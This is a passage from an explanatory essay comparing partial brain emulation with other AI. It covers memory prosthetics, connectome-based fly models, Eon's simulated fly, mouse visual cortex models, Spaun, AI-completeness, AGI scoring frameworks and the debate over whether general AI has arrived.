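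In people, the device has only assisted a hippocampus that was still working. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw an image, waited briefly, and picked it out from several others. Stimulating CA1 with the model's patterns while they looked at the image improved their performance by 37%. In a second test, which included images they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, the improvement was 35%. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that there were eight patients and quotes Hampson as saying that the device boosts patients' own memory rather than replacing it.

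These percentages are relative to performance without stimulation, so the gains can sound larger than they are. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, give the underlying scores for a larger group. Eleven patients with no history of head injury later recognised 81% of the images they had seen with stimulation and 71% of those they had seen without it, a relative gain of 15%. Patients with head injuries gained about as much. The original type of model produced a larger gain, from 66% to 90%, but only four of the uninjured patients received it. The study left out pictures of buildings because stimulation from a second type of model always made memory for them worse, so the benefit across all the images was probably smaller.

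The second type of model aims at particular content. It looks for the pattern of spikes that distinguishes, say, animals from tools in one patient's hippocampus, and replays that pattern when the patient sees an animal. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested it on 14 patients with five kinds of image. They had enough data to judge 67 combinations of patient and category:

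| Pattern used for stimulation | Memory improved | Memory worsened | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the category on the screen | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| For a different category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance. Each comparison also used only six or seven stimulated trials, so the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. The best results came from six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of them improved in at least one category. But in that group, patterns for the wrong category helped as often as they hurt, so the patterns were less specific than the researchers intended.

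Stimulation can evidently affect whether a memory forms, but nobody has used it to write a chosen memory into a human brain. In rodents, experimenters have made an animal fear a place by activating the neurons that had responded to that place while giving the animal an unpleasant stimulus. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain-Machine Interface* cautions that it is still unclear whether inducing patterns of activity could recreate a memory as rich as those of everyday life.

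The device matches the outputs of one stage of the hippocampus, so it simulates that stage. It stores nothing, so although it might help someone remember a few more faces, all of those memories would be in the person's brain.

### The fly's motion detectors

None of these devices uses a map of the brain's wiring. The best models that do are of the fruit fly, whose entire brain researchers have mapped. One reproduces the circuits a fly uses to detect motion. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took the connections between 64 types of neuron from electron microscope scans and repeated the pattern across the eye's field of view. This produced a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

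The scans did not show how quickly each neuron responds or how strongly a synapse acts. The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, and that all synapses from one given type to another are equally strong. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million for a model with no wiring diagram. They found the values by training the network, using ordinary AI methods, to work out how each part of a scene was moving in clips from an animated film. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

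They then compared the model's neurons with real ones that other researchers had measured in 26 studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. The team had trained 50 versions of the model. The typical prediction of the ten best was correct for all 32 types of neuron whose preference was known, and the best version got 30 right. The model also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which are the first neurons in the pathway to respond to motion in one direction and not in others.

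Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted which neurons preferred brighter light, but it did badly on the direction of motion. Training didn't help much when the model included only which types of neuron connect, and not the detailed pattern of connections. The model also failed when the researchers merged all the excitatory neurons into one type and all the inhibitory neurons into another, though merging the four kinds of T4 cell didn't make it worse. This is good evidence for Seung's parts-list approach, provided researchers identify the types correctly.

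The 50 versions also show that a model can detect motion well by a mechanism that flies don't use. In flies, one type of T4 cell responds to upward motion. In some versions it did too, in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the group with the direction reversed, a difference of less than half a percent. Someone who had only the wiring and the task could easily have picked a version with the direction reversed. A recording from that one type of cell would have been enough to rule out the wrong versions, and would also have settled how two of the cell types that feed into it behave.

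The model is a partial brain emulation at a coarse level of detail, because its neurons and connections correspond to real ones and much of its internal activity is right. It does not copy any one fly, since its wiring came from separate reconstructions, and it does not change after training. It covers only motion, one of several things the fly's visual system computes.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when this method should work, using artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain, copied its wiring but not its connection strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a typical correlation of 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging. But the method also needs a task to train on, and it is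 much easier to specify one for motion detection than for what one small region contributes to an accountant's judgement.

### Feeding and grooming from a wiring diagram

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did without training. They modelled the fly's whole central brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same simple rule. If $v$ is a neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input it is receiving through its synapses, then

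$$T\,\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - v_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

with $T$ = 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ = 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, $g$ in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if the synapses are excitatory and downwards if they are inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above its resting level, and then resets. On these figures, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 was the only number the researchers chose freely. The rest came from earlier measurements and models, from the connectome, and from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

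The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. This circuit is unusually easy to isolate because the taste neurons that start the movement and the motor neurons that carry it out are both in the scan. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100, so the response depends heavily on the specific wiring.

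In the largest test, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four.

Press reports give the model's accuracy as either 91% or 95%. Futurism reported that it predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the test with light, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct. Of all 164 predictions the researchers could check, 91% agreed with experiments. These included predictions about which neurons respond to a taste and which neurons a behaviour depends on. Neither figure measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

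Both figures also make the model look slightly better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. Without that test, 84% of the model's predictions were correct, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

Some of its correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e neurons, attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch neurons would strongly activate a key cell and that another group would not, although both connect to it directly. Recordings from living flies confirmed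 this.

The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding in real flies by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own cannot have any effect. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that matters for feeding and seems to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. Mandelbaum says a connectome lacks this kind of chemistry.

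Shiu and colleagues' model is a crude, static emulation of the feeding and grooming circuits. It covers nearly the whole central brain, yet even strong stimulation of the sugar neurons on one side activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. The rest were silent, whereas in a living fly they would be supplying signals about hunger, tiredness and recent experience. The model's success suggests that a simple reflex can work without most of those signals, at least in a laboratory test.

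### The mouse's visual cortex

The MICrONS project studied a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from one mouse. Researchers recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then scanned the same tissue with an electron microscope and found about 500 million synapses. The data include both the wiring and the activity of the same neurons, which is in principle what the builders of an emulation need.

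The main model of how these neurons respond, however, doesn't use the wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice. The network predicts each neuron's response from the video and the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed. Once it had learned what the eight mice had in common, the researchers could adapt it to the MICrONS mouse with only about 42 minutes of data from each recording.

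The researchers scored the network on new videos by correlating its predictions with the real activity, on a scale where 1 is the best any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. For the typical neuron in the MICrONS mouse, the network scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording. Networks trained on that mouse alone scored 0.48 to 0.65. In other mice, the network also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, despite training only on natural videos. For neurons that respond strongly to lines at a particular angle, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the measured one.

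This is a very good simulation but not an emulation, because nothing inside the network corresponds to the mouse's synapses. Still, the numbers the network learned for each neuron reflect some of the tissue's anatomy. From them, the researchers could identify the neuron's visual area, out of four, 68% of the time (25% by chance) and its anatomical type, out of 11, 32% of the time (9% by chance).

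Researchers are now using the network and the wiring together. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that neurons in one part of the visual cortex tend to respond to a wider range of images than the neurons that send them signals. Such findings might eventually help researchers infer a neuron's behaviour from its connections, which a human emulation would require. But Wang and colleagues modelled only mice passively watching a screen. The cubic millimetre also has the boundary problem on every side, because the scan cuts through fibres that bring in signals from elsewhere.

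### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the video showed "a copy of a biological brain", according to Futurism, and contrasted this with AI trained to mimic biology. He said that doing the same for a mouse was now a question of scale.

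Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. It says the team combined components that others had already published. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model (Shiu now works at Eon), and Lappalainen and colleagues' model supplied visual signals. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals from the body to the brain and commands back to the body.

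A real fly's brain sends commands through more than 1,000 descending neurons to the nerve cord, which turns them into leg movements. Eon's fly had no nerve cord. The team instead used the firing of a few selected descending and motor neurons to steer ready-made controllers.

| Behaviour | What the brain model did | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Set the forward speed, through a neuron called oDN1 | Leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
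| Turning | Activated two steering neurons, DNa01 and DNa02 | How sharply the fly turns for a given rate of firing |
| Cleaning the antennae | Responded to virtual dust by activating the neurons that command grooming | The movements of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Activated MN9 in response to sugar | How MN9's firing moves the simulated proboscis |
| Seeing | Received visual signals, which had little effect on behaviour | The visual signals themselves, from a separate model |
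| Escaping | Activated escape neurons when it ran without a body | Nothing yet, since the body can't carry out an escape |

Eon Systems compares this arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team set many of the links between the brain and the body by hand and concedes that these choices were somewhat arbitrary.

Critics focused on the walking. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the *C. elegans* connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its brain can't contain instructions for using them. The trained network must have supplied the skill, so a realistic walk is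 no evidence that a fly's brain is in control. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the motion-vision model, said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly.

The Transmitter says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. But Eon Systems says that its controllers learned by imitation and that the team set the links by hand. In both accounts, a trained controller moves the legs.

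The criticism applies less to the fly's switches from one activity to another. Dust activates grooming neurons and sugar activates MN9 because of connections in the fly's brain, and Shiu and colleagues had already shown that shuffled connections almost never activate MN9. But Eon Systems reports no such test of the model with a body, and the model without a body had already shown both responses. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly isn't a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

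It also can't learn, because the connections in the brain model never change. After finding bitter food in one corner a hundred times, the fly would be as likely as ever to go back. Hunger, hormones and most other internal states are missing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits Eon's fly with 91% "behavior accuracy", but that figure does not appear in Eon's own account. The figure matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu and colleagues' paper, which tested the brain model without a body.

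### A map that includes the nerve cord

In September 2026, a team from Google Research, the Janelia research campus, Cambridge and elsewhere published the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It covers about 166,700 neurons and, according to Nexithon Technologies, 124 million synaptic connections. It adds the nerve cord, mapped in the same animal as the brain, so researchers can now follow a command from the brain through the circuits that control the legs. Eon's team had to replace those circuits with trained controllers.

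The map also helps show how much of the work on one brain can be reused for the next. The team sorted the neurons into about 11,700 types and compared them with an earlier map of a female brain. They classed 8,069 types as the same in both sexes, 138 as different, and 360 as found in only one sex. If neurons of the same type also behave alike, most of what researchers learn about one fly's neurons will apply to another's. Checking the map by hand took an estimated 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Even so, only 40% of the synaptic connections have a checked neuron on both sides.

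Hobbyists quickly put the new connectome into video games. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a modification for the building game *Minecraft* that contains about 176,000 neurons in a compressed file of 23 megabytes. It drops any connection with fewer than five synaptic contacts and uses the same type of simple neuron as Shiu and colleagues' model. These projects show that a connectome is cheap to copy and run once someone else has paid to make it. They add little evidence that the models behave like flies, because a fly's brain didn't evolve for anything like *Minecraft* and there is no real fly behaviour in the game to compare with the model's.

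The new map therefore removes one reason for an emulation of a fly to be poor, but in a model built from the map alone, the connections would stay fixed, as they do in Eon's.

### Spaun

No research group has copied the tissue that any animal uses to reason. The best-known brain model that does something like reasoning is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012. They designed it without using a brain scan.

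Spaun has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, an eye that sees small images of digits and symbols, and a simulated arm that writes its answers. It can perform eight tasks, including copying a digit in the handwriting it was shown, remembering a list, counting, and answering questions about a list. The hardest task is to work out and continue a pattern, such as writing 555 after seeing 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55. Spaun recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy, compared with about 98% for people. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

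Shiu and colleagues began with a fly's connections and looked for what they did, whereas Eliasmith's team built Spaun by beginning with theories of what each part of the human brain does. One such theory is that a particular set of regions chooses the next action. The team then calculated connection strengths that would make groups of neurons perform those functions. Spaun's parts are named after brain regions and connected in a broadly similar way, but none of its synapses corresponds to one in anyone's brain. Spaun is brain-derived AI, close to the kind Byrnes favours.

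Spaun can learn a little. In one task it chooses among three options that are rewarded at different rates, and it adjusts its connections to favour the best one. But it can't learn a ninth task, because its designers would have to add whatever that task required. The scanned accountant would come with decades of learned skills that nobody had to specify, whereas Spaun has only the abilities its designers understood well enough to build.

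### From the senses to reasoning

Copying has worked much better for the ear than for the hippocampus. A cochlear implant can give a deaf person enough hearing to hold a conversation, while the memory device raised recognition from 71% to 81% in people who could already form memories. Nobody has copied a circuit for reasoning, so there is none to test.

This decline may come partly from differences in how easily researchers can check their work. They can see whether a fly extends its proboscis, and they knew which way T4 cells respond before anyone modelled them. Nobody has a comparable record of how the neurons an accountant uses to decide whether an invoice is fraudulent should respond, so a copy of those neurons could be wrong without its builders being able to tell.

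The successful cases also don't involve the slow rules, because detecting motion, tasting sugar and cleaning an antenna all take a few seconds at most. So the results so far support the claim that some faculties are much easier to copy than a whole mind, but only for quick responses to sensory input.

Even copying vision alone would be a much larger task for a person than for a fly. Carlsmith estimates that the human visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the accountant's would contain roughly one to nine billion, about 19,000 to 190,000 times as many as the fly model has. Researchers have neither a wiring diagram for these neurons nor a complete list of their types.

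## Human faculties that AI has matched without copying the brain

Ordinary software, trained on images and text without using any brain tissue, can already read the accountant's invoices. Matching a faculty's performance this way has progressed much further than copying the brain. It also tests whether one faculty is easier to reproduce than all of them. For decades, many AI researchers thought that reproducing any one of the most important faculties would be no easier than reproducing them all.

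### AI-complete tasks

Researchers called a task "AI-complete" if they thought it was as hard as building strong AI. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes a 1991 definition from the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. Its examples are human-level vision and human-level language understanding. According to the dictionary, these problems might look modular, but every attempt to solve them had failed because they seemed to need so much context and intelligence.

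Translation was a classic example. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a child's play enclosure. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know a toy box won't fit inside a writing tool. A machine would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and Bar-Hillel thought that idea hardly deserved discussion. Even a long list of facts wouldn't be enough, because people constantly infer new ones. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.

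In his encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro argued that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. He considered vision, learning and robotics AI-complete too.

Yampolskiy tried to define AI-completeness exactly. He imagined a "human oracle" that can solve any problem that some human can solve. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a reasonably fast program can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into a case of it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, qualifies because the judge can ask anything. Chess does not qualify because a chessboard can't hold enough information to represent every possible question.

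Yampolskiy lists translation only as a likely candidate, but a proof might go as follows. Czech has different words for male and female nurses. Suppose an English text reads: "If 391 is a prime number, the nurse is a woman. Otherwise, the nurse is a man. The nurse was late." To translate the last sentence into Czech, a program has to work out that 391 is not prime, since it is 17 × 23. A writer could build any other yes-or-no question into a text in the same way, so a program that never mistranslated anything could answer every yes-or-no question that humans can.

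The hardest texts to translate can be far harder than typical ones, as with protein folding, but people almost never write them. A program can therefore translate nearly everything people write without being able to do everything people can do.

### Translation and conversation

Machines matched human translators well before they could match people at everything else, so translation was not AI-complete in practice. In the annual WMT translation competition, annotators mark errors in both machine and human translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that a human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year, the two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth out of 19 entries. The human translators weren't necessarily the best available, since annotators found errors in between 19%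 and 87% of their passages, depending on the competition and the languages.

Machines still make mistakes that a competent translator would avoid. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples across 109 languages. In the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for women.

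Bar-Hillel worried about this kind of sentence because he thought a machine would lack the knowledge needed to translate it. The models probably contain that knowledge but didn't apply it here, since they would almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether the holders of a men's record are men. We can't tell from the collection how common such errors are, because Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed on it.

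Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires broad knowledge, but wrong to think that machines couldn't have it. Nobody had to compile that knowledge in an encyclopedia, because models learned much of it from text. The idea of AI-completeness was partly right, because the training that made models good at translation also made them good at conversation and answering questions.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 Turing test in which people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time. Yampolskiy argues that a machine that passes the Turing test should be able to do anything a human can, but he assumes that any question might come up. A five-minute chat is too short to test longer tasks, such as a month's bookkeeping. At the time, leading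 models still made mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that engineers could get a computer to play draughts like an adult far more easily than they could give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, which feel effortless but take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people are not very good at it and engineers have less to match.

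The early history of AI fits it well. Shapiro describes SAINT, James Slagle's program from the early 1960s, which solved integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students. No program of that time could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. Later history fits less well:

| Ability | When machines roughly matched people | Does the order fit the paradox? |
|---|---|---|
| First-year calculus problems | Early 1960s | Yes, a recent human skill came early |
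| Chess at world champion level | 1997 | Yes |
| Sorting photographs by subject | Mid-2010s | Partly, since vision came after chess but before language |
| Translation between major languages | About 2024 | No, language is recent in evolution but came late |
| Research mathematics | 2026 | No, a very recent skill came later still |
| Physical work in unfamiliar homes | Not yet | Yes, an ancient skill is still missing |

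The supply of training data explains the later part of the table better. Developers had billions of labelled or captioned photographs and a large share of everything people have written. In mathematics, programs can also check many answers automatically, so a model can practise on its own. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do while folding laundry. Moravec's explanation may account for part of the delay in robotics, but it can't account for machines learning to sort photographs before they could hold a conversation.

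AI training has gone furthest in language and mathematics. Copying brain tissue has worked best for simple sensory circuits and has not reached reasoning. The two orders are nearly reversed, so a faculty that is among the easiest to reproduce by one method can be among the hardest by the other.

### Scores in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly machines had matched human faculties. It used ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities drawn from a century of research with intelligence tests. Each domain was worth 10 points, so a machine with all the abilities of a well-educated adult would score 100. The scoring excluded physical skills.

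| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing new memories. In one memory test, a user asks for a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 had much the same problem as a frozen emulation, because its connection strengths did not change with use. Its scores also show the gap in Shapiro's argument, since a system can have encyclopedic knowledge and excellent language without the rest of human intelligence.

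Developers partly compensated for the missing memory by letting models reread long records or search through documents. The accountant keeps notes too, but also gets better at the job in ways the notes don't record. Hendrycks and colleagues call the developers' workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models look more general than they are. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it breaks down on tasks with weeks of accumulated material. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, so a model that kept good notes could get some credit for memory. They admit that this is a bit like saying that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

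A total out of 100 lets strengths hide weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore combined the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with a generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average, which was 58% for GPT-5 in the version of the scores that Fourati used. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the weakest domains. GPT-5 scored 16% at $p = 0$, which gives the geometric mean, and almost nothing at $p = -1$. Averaging over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

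The lower figures are partly an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been nearly 40%. He is still right that memory was the bottleneck. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add only three points to its ordinary average but would raise its geometric mean to roughly 55%.

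These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems. Assessing later models therefore requires other tests.

### Mathematics and paid work in December 2026

AI now largely outperforms human specialists in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

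AI does much less well on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so it still fails on most projects.

A mathematical problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it, and a proof is either correct or not. But a freelancer has to work out what the client wants, keep many files consistent and notice when the result looks wrong. Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first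 attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. On Burnell and colleagues' list, these look more like failures of metacognition and executive function than of reasoning.

A score of 41.3% doesn't by itself show that the model is less capable than a person, because the index compares the model with a different specialist on each project, in fields that include animation and architecture. An accountant would probably fail nearly all of these projects, but could spend a year learning animation and then do better.

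### Whether strong AI has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that machines already have human-level general intelligence. They say critics demand more from machines than from people. According to Johnson, who reported on the article for the university, they point out that no human knows everything or has mastered every field. They also don't think general intelligence requires a body that can move, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

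Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. Since then, AI has produced mathematics that arguably belongs to the third.

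Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good test results are weak evidence, because developers can train models on the tests or on very similar material. They say that "AGI" originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas current models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set their goals and correct their errors. They also play down AI's early successes with open mathematical problems as mostly recombining known techniques, an argument that has become much less convincing. Their point about long tasks has held up better, though the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year weakens it.

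In *AI and the human mind* (2026), Alfredo Vannacci objects to treating people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. He argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which explains their behaviour without invoking intelligence, and that no such alternative explanation exists for humans.

This argument would also deny intelligence to people if we understood their brains. The accountant would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything the accountant does in terms of neurons. A whole brain emulation would run on rules that its builders had written down, so by Vannacci's standard it might never count as intelligent, however well it did the accounts. Someone can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a particular problem, just as Jonas and Kording could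 know every transistor in a chip without understanding how it ran *Donkey Kong*. Bergen, one of the four academics, says that nobody yet understands why these systems work so well.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the claim in Nature depends on functionalism, a theory of what minds are. Like Searle's argument, this objection is about whether the models think or understand, not what they can do.

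Much of the dispute over whether AI has arrived is about how to define it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI has arrived because it outperforms educated adults on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that required a balanced profile of human abilities or efficient learning of new skills. Definitions based on replacing human labour gave no clear answer, because the evidence was missing.

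Models already have more skills than any one person, which supports the claim that strong AI has arrived. But if general intelligence means the ability to learn any of a very wide range of skills, as a person can, what matters is what a model can learn after its developers have finished training it. The evidence that models can learn this way is weak. GPT-5 could not store new memories, and the later results on freelance work and Epoch AI's tasks don't measure whether a model gets better at a job over months.

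### Copies made from behaviour

Developers trained these models on text that people had written, such as novels, proofs and letters to clients, without copying anyone's brain. Such text records human faculties in use, so one might think of a language model as a loose copy of those faculties, made from what they produced.

The most direct attempt to copy a human faculty without copying the brain is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment.

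Even perfect predictions of this kind wouldn't show that Centaur chooses in the way people do. Suppose the accountant chooses £40 for certain over a 50% chance of £100. One explanation is that each extra pound matters less to the accountant than the one before. If the value of a sum is its square root, the £40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble is worth $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. Another explanation is that the accountant refuses any bet that might pay nothing. Both rules predict the same choice here, but they differ if the chance of winning rises to 90%. The gamble is then worth 9 under the first rule, so the accountant should take it, but under the second the accountant should still refuse.

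Testing a model in new situations can distinguish between rules that fit the old data equally well. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments with different stories and structures and on an unfamiliar type of problem, and it still predicted people's choices well. This is good evidence that it learned more than a list of answers. But many mechanisms could pass the same tests. Similarly, some of the fly models in Lappalainen and colleagues' study detected motion almost perfectly with cells that responded in the wrong direction.

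Centaur also seems to work differently from a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in language models that rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and they were confident when people withheld judgment because they had little evidence.

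Whether a model works like a brain matters less for strong AI than for emulation. A machine that does the accounts well is useful however it works, and a memory for 256 digits would be an advantage. But predicting what a human accountant would do under stress, or after a stroke, requires a model that does things for the same internal reasons as the accountant. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. But a model can predict brain activity without being an emulation, as the model of the mouse's visual cortex does. Disabling part of Centaur would be a stronger test, but nobody knows which part of a brain to compare it with.

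## Whether partial emulation, whole emulation or other AI comes first

A laboratory that emulates the accountant's whole brain also emulates that brain's visual system. The first partial emulation of a human brain therefore can't come later than the first whole one, however the brain is organised.

This conclusion is weak, though, because it allows partial and whole emulation to arrive on the same day and doesn't establish when either will arrive. In fruit flies there is already a gap, since a fairly good model of the fly's motion detectors appeared in 2024 and nobody has yet emulated a whole fly.

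An early partial emulation also might not be intelligent. A copy of the visual system could only see, though a copy of a larger part might do much more. Byrnes thinks that the cortex and a few structures that work closely with it run the learning algorithms behind human intelligence, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives such as hunger and compassion. If he is right about what these parts do, a copy of the learning parts, with some artificial goal in place of the drives, might be strong AI before anyone had emulated a whole brain.

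A partial emulation also does not automatically speed up other AI. Engineers had programs that detect motion long before anyone modelled the fly's circuit, so AI developers probably learned very little from the model.

### Ten problems and one obstacle

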